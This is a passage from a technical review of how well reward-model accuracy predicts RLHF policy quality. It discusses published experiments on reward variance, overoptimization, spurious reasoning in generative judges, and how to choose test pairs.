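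Publicly available reward models show a similar contrast between the two methods. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to choose among 16 responses to questions from seven capability benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the scores of the responses they chose had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. When they trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models, the benchmark was mostly useful for identifying the weak ones. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce about equally good policies. But they report the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of settings, which probably hides some differences, because stopping at the best point avoids much of the damage from overoptimization.

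Best-of-n results are easier to predict than PPO results. In best-of-n, the starting policy writes every candidate response, so the reward model ranks responses much like those it can be tested on in advance. PPO changes what the policy writes, which makes the reward model's accuracy on old responses less relevant as training goes on.

DPO with a reward model as the labeller is closer to best-of-n in this respect. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each of nine reward models selected a best response, and the response at a randomly chosen rank was used as the rejected one. The resulting DPO policies were compared on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, using 12,190 votes.

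Of the metrics Frick and colleagues tried on human preference data, accuracy best predicted the policies' ratings. Their evaluations reached a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Other metrics measured whether a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models in the same order as people did, and these had almost no correlation with those ratings. A reward model can apparently rank whole models well while misjudging many individual pairs of responses, and DPO trains on those pairs.

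This is the best evidence in favour of accuracy, because people judged the final policies, but it rests on only nine data points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 with nine points runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the metric having been the best of many candidates. The policies were also hard to tell apart, with ratings from 1172 to 1216. Four scored slightly below the starting model's 1178, though within the margin of error, and one of those four was trained with the largest reward model in the experiment, which had 340 billion parameters.

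### From accuracy to overoptimization

If a reward model's errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a policy's apparent improvement is real. Wen and colleagues derive the relationship from a simple model in which the reward model's score $r$ is the gold reward plus independent noise:

$$r=r^*+z,\qquad r^*\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_r^2),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

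Suppose training raises the average score $r$ by one point. In this model, the gold reward rises by

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

so $d$ is the share of the gain that is real. Wen and colleagues leave the accuracy $Q$ as an integral and solve it numerically, but for normal distributions it simplifies to

$$Q=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. An accuracy of 60% means that only about 10% of the gain is real. At 75% half of it is real, and at 90% about 90% is.

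Real policies depart from this curve, and Wen and colleagues found clear outliers even with best-of-n. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as the gold reward, gold scores hardly fell as optimization became stronger. When the gold reward was a model with 15% flipped labels, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly every other reward model, including some with similar accuracy to those in the first case. The simple model cannot produce such a fall, because it assumes that a fixed share of every gain is real.

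The assumption most likely to fail is that the noise is independent of the response. A reward model that overrates long answers makes systematic errors, and a policy can learn the pattern. If two reward models were both 75% accurate, but one made scattered errors and the other made errors that all favoured length, the second would probably produce a much worse policy. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their correlations may be higher than a developer would see with a biased AI judge.

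In their appendix, besides flipping labels, they also varied the reward models' base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the amount of training data, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted the best-of-n policy much less well when the reward models differed in the amount of training data than when they differed in base model. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy to be told apart by it. Training sets that differ in difficulty might well cause the same problem.

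### Lineage and reasons

A reward model that scores well can also fail because it is a poor match for the policy it trains. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the best-scoring reward models were trained from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model, and these often failed to improve the policy. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts, though the model from which the reward model was trained had a stronger effect. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap.

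For this reason, Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Researchers who compare training sets of different difficulty should likewise build every reward model from the same starting model, because differences between starting models could easily outweigh the effect of difficulty.

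Generative reward models write out their reasons, which makes a different kind of hidden failure visible. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model acting as judge, with RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model. Each supplied the rewards in a separate run training the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and instruction following. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

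Their accuracy gave no warning of this. The difference lay in what Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts for which the stated reason does not match a reference explanation:

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Spurious: Qwen3-14B | Spurious: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
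| Human preference pairs from Frick and colleagues | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, and the reward model scores it higher because of the list. That counts as a correct judgment, but a policy trained with this reward model could learn to add lists without becoming more sympathetic.

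Lai and colleagues combined the two measures into a fidelity score, the share of pairs with both the right verdict and a sound reason. This score correlated with the policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

That comparison probably makes accuracy look worse than it is, because the collapsed run has a large influence. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations between accuracy and policy results of 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, at 0.81 to 0.92, but its advantage is much smaller, and six points are too few to establish it firmly. Accuracy seems to have ranked the ordinary cases tolerably well but did not predict the collapse, which may be the case that matters most to a developer.

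Another reason for caution is that Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may account for part of its advantage. Finally, a model's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

Still, in one case in Lai and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model for accuracy alone did not improve the policy. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy's average score fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. When they trained the same model to give sound reasons as well, its accuracy was about the same, at 89.8%, and the policy scored 59.7.

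A discriminative reward model outputs a score without written reasons that developers could check. They can instead test whether it relies on superficial cues by using pairs in which the response with the cue is the worse one, such as a cold bulleted list paired with a sympathetic paragraph.

### Better policies from less accurate reward models

Some experiments even report that a less accurate reward model can lead to a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers. Stopping training at different points gave accuracies from 44% to 77%. They then used PPO to train three T5 models with fewer than a billion parameters each. For every task and model size, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

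The evidence that accuracy itself does harm is weak. Three other reward models judged the final policies, and these were hardly better than the ones under test:

| Task | Highest accuracy among the reward models under test | Accuracy of the judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 70% | 70.9% |

A policy could therefore have scored best partly by suiting the judge's mistakes. Looking for the single best policy also favours reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. If ten reward models were equally useful and the results differed only by chance, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. A fairer comparison would fit a trend across all the reward models and repeat each PPO run with several seeds.

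Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give more suitable rewards. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which fits the idea that reward variance matters as well as accuracy. For factuality, however, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one.

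In the RLCD experiments, Yang and colleagues tested their RLAIF reward models on 2,000 human-labelled harmlessness pairs. The model trained on labels from LLaMA-7B matched the human labels 35.6% of the time, and the one trained on labels from LLaMA-30B matched them 45.7% of the time, both worse than chance. Yet the policy trained with the second reward model was reasonably good at avoiding harmful answers, while the policy trained with the first was poor.

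Yang and colleagues did not compare the RLAIF policies directly with the untrained model, but their other comparisons allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 preferred the policy from contrastive pairs to the untrained model in 78.9% of harmlessness comparisons, and to the 30B RLAIF policy in 60.3%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 30B RLAIF policy would beat the untrained model about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 46% for the 7B policy, which is no improvement.

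They offer several explanations for the low agreement. The AI judge was instructed to favor helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the two can conflict, so it may have applied a different standard from the annotators. A small model asked which answer is less harmful may also pick the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful". The human labels may also contain errors or biases.

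Adding worked examples to the judge's instructions raised the 30B reward model's accuracy to 57.0%, but the resulting policy was not clearly better. It answered many different requests with the same sentence, which said it wasn't sure how to help and offered to ask some questions. GPT-4 preferred it to the contrastive policy in 57.9% of comparisons for harmlessness, but in only 43.1% for helpfulness. The examples covered only harmlessness, so they probably brought the reward model closer to the harmlessness labels but made it reward useful answers less.

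Accuracy below 50% does not prove that a reward model will make the policy worse. The model could be right about the large differences that training relies on and wrong about many smaller ones, or it could follow a standard that the test labels don't reflect. The opposite result for the 7B model suggests that developers should treat accuracy this low as a strong warning and find out which explanation applies.

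### Which pairs to test on

Test prompts should resemble the prompts used in reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy gains much worse than accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set, and even correlated negatively with those gains. Frick and colleagues likewise found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with human ratings of the policies, though they had deliberately selected reward models that scored well on it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also proposes a version of accuracy that accounts for how harmful each error is.

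Wen and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the policy's mathematics results, while accuracy in the other categories correlated with them at 0.34 at most. With PPO, testing the reward model on the same category as the policy did not reliably raise the correlation, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others. But the PPO correlation fell steadily as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts.

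Surprisingly, the source of the test responses mattered less. Accuracy on responses from the policy's own starting model had a correlation of 0.64 with best-of-n results, against 0.75 for accuracy on RewardBench's original mixture of models. With PPO, the correlations were 0.65 for the starting model's responses and 0.61 for the original mixture. However, all ten reward models shared a lineage with the policy, and testing on the policy's own responses might be more useful for detecting the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

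The quality of the two responses had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then drew the preferred and rejected ones from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs had a preferred response from the middle and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a preferred response from near the top and a rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy towards highly ranked responses and makes errors about those responses more harmful.

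So the best test pairs for PPO contain good responses, but they are not the closest calls. The noise model suggests why. A reward model with noise $\sigma$ ranks a pair correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap in gold reward and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take two reward models, one with noise of 1 and the other with noise of 1.5:

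| Gap in gold reward | Accuracy with noise of 1 | Accuracy with noise of 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.3% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 92.1% | 82.7% | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.7 points |

Pairs of responses with a moderate gap in quality are best for telling two reward models apart, because both models score near chance on very close pairs and high on very distant ones. Wrong labels make close pairs even less useful. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so the measured difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

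Test pairs should also differ in the quality that the policy is supposed to have. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both responses are factual, relevant and helpful, but only one meets a particular user's needs. Across six reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, when a judge scored the policies by the users' own criteria. Two older personalized test sets had correlations of at most 0.14. The idea is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it, because with six reward models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

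Average accuracy can also hide a reward model's weakness in particular categories. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted human ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. A reward model that averages 75% but scores 55% on safety prompts may therefore be a worse choice than one that scores 72% in every category.

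### More responses per prompt

Developers can get more information from each test prompt by ranking several responses instead of two. Five responses, for example, give ten pairs. Wen and colleagues compared several measures calculated this way. The figures below show how each measure correlates (Spearman) with the normalised drop ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
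| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| $\xi$ correlation, five responses per prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, five responses per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The $\xi$ correlation, which measures how closely the reward model's ranking of the responses follows the gold ranking, did best overall, but all the gains are small. The larger benefit of five responses is stability. Over 64 resampled test sets, the spread of the correlation for accuracy fell from 0.039 to 0.015 with best-of-n, and from 0.047 to 0.018 with PPO.

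For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The case for more responses per prompt is weaker when labelling is the main expense. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators who sort the responses by comparing two at a time. With the same number of comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped best-of-n, up to a point, but made no significant difference for PPO.

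Calibration error had almost no predictive value. To calculate it, Wen and colleagues grouped pairs by score gap and compared the reward model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap. A useless reward model that gives every response almost the same score and ranks them at random is well calibrated, because it predicts 50% accuracy and achieves 50%. Doubling all of a good reward model's scores would spoil its calibration without changing which response best-of-n selects.

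Calibration may matter more in ordinary PPO training than in this experiment, because the experiment left out the KL penalty, whose effect depends on the scale of the scores.

### What accuracy is good for

It is reasonable to use accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-n and to reject weak reward models before PPO, but accuracy is much less useful for choosing between good ones. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so sampling noise alone could reverse the order of two reward models a point apart. Even a real difference of that size may matter less than lineage or a bias that the policy can exploit.

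A useful test set for PPO would take its prompts from the same source as reinforcement learning but keep them out of reward-model training. It would include pairs of good responses that differ moderately in quality, and pairs in which superficial cues favor the worse response. Developers would label the pairs by the standard they will later apply to the policy and report results separately for each category. They could then catch failures like the one with RRM-32B by doing short PPO runs with the two or three best candidates, as long as they also measured the policy's quality independently of the reward. The independent measure is necessary because the reward kept rising in the RRM-32B run too.

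### Test-pair difficulty and training-pair difficulty

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on the difficulty of the test pairs. In the noise model, a reward model whose noise varies as much as the gold reward scores 75% on random pairs, 87.5% on the half with larger gaps in gold reward, and 62.5% on the half with smaller gaps. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so its effect on a policy would be the same.

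The difficulty of training pairs can change the reward model itself, so evidence about test-pair difficulty can't settle questions about training-pair difficulty, or the reverse. Test pairs with a moderate gap may predict the policy best because they reveal differences between reward models, but that doesn't make them the best pairs to train on. A close pair with an unreliable label is a poor test item, but whether it is also a poor training example depends on what the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs.

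The difficulty of the training data is easy to confuse with the difficulty of the test, because developers often split one dataset into training and test pairs. If a developer removes the half of the pairs whose responses are closest in quality before making the split, accuracy could rise from 75% to 87.5% without any improvement in the reward model. The developer might conclude that easier training data had produced a better reward model, when accuracy had risen only because the test pairs were easier.

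Comparisons between training sets need one fixed test set. Qi and colleagues tested all their reward models on RewardBench, so the higher accuracy they found after training on hard pairs could not come from an easier test. A fixed test set is also needed to find out whether training-pair difficulty predicts anything that accuracy does not. If each reward model has its own test set, the accuracy figures partly reflect difficulty, and a statistical analysis cannot separate how much each contributes to a policy's success.

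## What else to measure in the reward model before reinforcement learning

Accuracy doesn't show how far apart a reward model's scores are or which responses the model scores wrongly, and both can change what the policy learns. Developers can measure the spread by scoring a few thousand responses from the starting policy. They also need trusted labels to find the mistakes.

### Reward variance

Reward variance is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses a given policy is likely to write. For a prompt $x$ it is

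$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently. The last expression connects variance to pair difficulty: it is half the average squared reward distance between two random samples from the policy. If random pairs have small reward distances, the reward variance is low.

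Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, whose true quality is 1, 2, 3 and 4. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is 0.000125. Another scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. It misranks the two middle responses, so its accuracy is 83%, but the variance of its scores is 0.0625, which is 500 times higher.

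The less accurate model can still be the better one for reinforcement learning. In the simplest kind of policy, every response has its own adjustable number, a logit, and raising the logit makes the response more likely. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO, then change each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big)$$

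if there is no KL penalty. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 under the accurate model, and 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 under the other. The less accurate model pushes the middle responses slightly the wrong way, but average true quality still starts to rise 20 times as fast.

Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so the accurate model would be the better choice there. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

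### Why low variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on how long reinforcement learning takes. If $t_\gamma$ is the time until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, then

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)^{1/3}}$$

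where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 500 makes the minimum time about eight times longer. High variance removes this obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress.

When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which rules out a slow start followed by faster training.

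Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain, while training with one that misranks almost every pair can be fast. In the slow case, the reward model ranks the likely responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. In the fast case, it gives a single good response a high score and ranks the rest in a scrambled order. These are extreme constructions, but at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

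### Putting scores on a common scale

Variances are comparable only if the scores are on the same scale. Multiplying the accurate model's four scores by 22 would bring its variance close to the other model's, and the accurate model would then produce faster progress.

To put their reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy. For each reward model, they subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores and divided by the standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, so the average reward variance is the fraction that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose among responses to any one prompt.

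Scaling up the scores probably won't solve the problem of low variance. Razin and colleagues warn that it also amplifies noise in the estimated gradient, and in their preliminary experiments it did not change the trends. When they used a different scaling to give every reward model the same average variance during training, higher variance on the original scale was still associated with faster reward gains. The theorem alone doesn't explain this association, which may partly reflect something else, such as how evenly the reward model separates responses across prompts.

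### Variance and accuracy in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts. They varied the share of prompts for which the starting policy wrote both responses, and kept UltraFeedback's own responses for the rest. They used ArmoRM to label every pair and as the gold reward. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which lowers the variance without changing any ranking.

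| Share of prompts with policy-written pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Shrunken ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The shrunken ArmoRM improved the policy more slowly than most of the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one imperfect reward model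 raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the shrunken model, which is artificial. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses give the same ranking, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It does show that accuracy on other models' responses can mislead. Of the five, the reward model trained without policy-written pairs had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but the lowest variance.

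With the smaller Pythia-1B, variance alone had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gain in gold reward, compared with 0.89 for the average of variance and accuracy. Developers should therefore measure both.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. In the four-response example, suppose a policy writes each of the two middle responses 49% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The variance of the scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 is then 0.0049, about 13 times lower than before.

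Razin and colleagues prove that two policies of equal average quality can need different reward models for this reason. They trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and which reward model produced the highest gold reward depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased the rewards it assigned the most, but this did not lead to a higher gold reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

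In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, some high-scoring reward models failed when they came from a different starting model than the policy. Policy dependence may help explain this, though low variance is only one possible cause of the failures.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues classify a reward model's errors by their effect on the gold reward during training.

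| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | Training can make the bad response dominant |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can settle on it and improve very slowly |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Benign, unless the response is the best one | Training makes the response less likely anyway |
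| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign | It has almost no influence on the updates |
| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy avoids settling on it |

The beneficial case is the most surprising. In one simulation, the best of five responses has a true reward of 1 but a starting probability of only 5%. A mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad responses, each with a true reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. For the wifi prompt, the best response might be a refusal that suggests asking for a guest password, and the mediocre one might be a refusal with no suggestion.

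The average true reward is 0. Training on the true rewards therefore raises the logit of the mediocre response, a bare refusal, at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the logit of the best response at only 0.05. The policy soon produces almost nothing but bare refusals, and then learning stalls because nearly all its responses get the same reward. If the reward model wrongly gives the bare refusal −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The logit of the best response then rises at a rate of 0.095 while that of the bare refusal falls at 0.05, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response is rare enough.

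Starting variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the error, so it would have wrongly predicted faster training with the true rewards here. Training on the true rewards is slow because the variance collapses once the policy mostly produces the mediocre response. Developers should therefore measure variance again at a few checkpoints during reinforcement learning.

None of this justifies giving mediocre responses low scores on purpose. The proof assumes that learning one response doesn't affect the others. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and a low score for bare refusals could make the better refusal less likely too.

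The guarantee for rare responses also holds only if their starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare answer that the reward model overrates can therefore become common in a long training run even if it hardly matters in a short one.

Shang and colleagues also saw policies stall in real language models. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once, and it already followed one much more often than the other. When following each rule earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easier rule. When it earned a reward only for following both, it could learn both, but in one setting about half the runs learned neither.

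### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers usually have preference labels but no gold scores, so they can't classify every error. Shang and colleagues instead adjust accuracy to forgive one kind of misranking that is unlikely to do harm. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of test pairs, harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{1}\Big[r_\phi(x,y^-)<\max\big\{r_\phi(x,y^+),\,\bar r(x)\big\}\Big]$$

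where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They estimate the policy's average score $\bar r(x)$ from ten responses. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.4. This counts as an error if the policy's average is 0.35, but not if it is 0.55, because training would then make both responses less likely.

They trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Their published scores give these Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward:

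| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly did better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models and made little or no difference for the others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were almost identical for every reward model. This policy has had no instruction tuning, so its average score was probably below those of nearly all the test responses, which left almost no errors for harm-aware accuracy to discount. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does.

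Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy gave the largest gain for both Llama policies. Choosing by ordinary accuracy gave a gain that was 26% smaller for the 3B policy and 18% smaller for the 1B policy. For OLMo, choosing by harm-aware accuracy was worse, with a gain 22% below the best, compared with 16% below for ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to test responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

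Neither measure predicted the worst failure, in which a small InternLM2 reward model lowered the gold reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9 points. Every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the policy trained with the InternLM2 model to the starting policy in only 0.9% of comparisons. Yet this reward model was 82.8% accurate, better than seven of the other twelve, and it produced the largest gain for OLMo. As with RRM-32B, a short trial run would probably have revealed the problem.

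### Reasons behind correct verdicts

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the written reasons of generative reward models, as Lai and colleagues do. It measures the share of human annotators' specific reasons that also appear in the model's explanation. Training a reward model only to give correct verdicts lowered this share from 25% to 21%, but rewarding both correct verdicts and sound reasons raised it to 37%.

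The policy trained with the second reward model scored 69.1 for creative writing on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 for the policy trained with the first. On the benchmark's hard prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the second reward model was also more accurate, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks compared with 80.3% for the first. Its policy's higher scores therefore don't show that sound reasons help predict policy performance once accuracy is known.

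### Hypothesis: easy pairs leave the policy's usual responses unseparated

The difficulty of the training pairs could affect both variance and where errors occur. No published study seems to have varied only difficulty and measured either effect, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

A reward model trained only on easy pairs, such as a refusal paired with a recommendation for a hacking app, may learn only to recognise refusals. Once the policy refuses almost every time, all its responses get about the same score, so reward variance is low and the policy improves slowly.

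Easy pairs might instead teach a reward model to separate responses more strongly in general. In Pang and colleagues' DPO experiments, easier pairs led to larger reward margins during training, while harder pairs led to limited separation. But the responses in the easier pairs differed more to begin with, so these margins don't show how well either policy would separate the same set of responses. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses margins to argue that DPO gets a clearer signal from examples with high preference variance, a related measure.

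The experiment by Razin and colleagues is the closest to a test of the hypothesis. Raising the share of policy-written pairs in the reward model's training data from 0% to 75% nearly doubled the reward variance. Label noise can't explain the increase, because ArmoRM supplied both the labels and the gold reward. The result fits the hypothesis, since two samples from one policy are probably harder to tell apart than UltraFeedback's responses, which come from many models. But policy-written pairs may also help because they resemble the responses the reward model will have to score.

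Another of their experiments supports this second explanation. They first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, which made the policy's writing more like the dataset. Reward variance was then 0.746 with no policy-written pairs and 0.755 with only policy-written pairs. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 0.374 and 0.660.

A direct test would use only responses from the policy. An experimenter could draw ten responses to each prompt and rank them by gold reward. Pairs far apart in rank would form an easy training set, and adjacent pairs a hard one. The two reward models should have the same starting model, number of pairs and source of labels. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on easy pairs will have lower reward variance on new responses from the policy, and the gold reward will rise more slowly when the policy is trained with it. Equal or higher variance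 would refute the hypothesis. If variance were lower but the gold reward rose just as fast, difficulty would affect variance, but that change in variance would not affect how fast the policy improves.

### Hypothesis: noisy hard pairs misrank the policy's usual responses

The same number of wrong labels might do more damage among hard pairs than among contrastive pairs. Hard pairs often contain two responses that the policy might easily generate, so a wrong label can train the reward model to overrate a common response, which is one of the harmful errors. In contrastive pairs, a wrong label is more likely to involve a response that the policy rarely generates.

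The kind of label noise also matters, because random mistakes mainly shrink the gaps between scores, while a consistent bias in the judge can reverse them. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting score gap for even a clear pair is about $\log 3=1.1$, compared with 2.4 if 8% are wrong.

To test this, an experimenter could label the same hard pairs twice, once with the AI judge and once with the gold reward, and train a reward model on each set. The experimenter would then count how often each model misranks two of the policy's own responses and scores the worse one above the policy's average. If the hypothesis is right, the judge's labels should lead to more of these errors, and the difference should grow with the share of hard pairs. If the gold labels led to just as many errors, label noise would not be the cause, and the reward model might be unable to learn such subtle differences.

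*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports a result that fits the hypothesis. A policy did worse when its reward model was trained on all the pairs than when the reward model was trained only on robust pairs, chosen by how the loss behaved during training. This suggests that some pairs do harm, but it doesn't show whether they cause errors on the policy's usual responses.

In the table from Razin and colleagues, policy-written pairs with correct labels raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, so close pairs may well help when their labels are right. But the best of these reward models still misranked about a third of the pairs, so label noise can't be the only reason for errors on close pairs.

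### Hypothesis: training order changes the final variance

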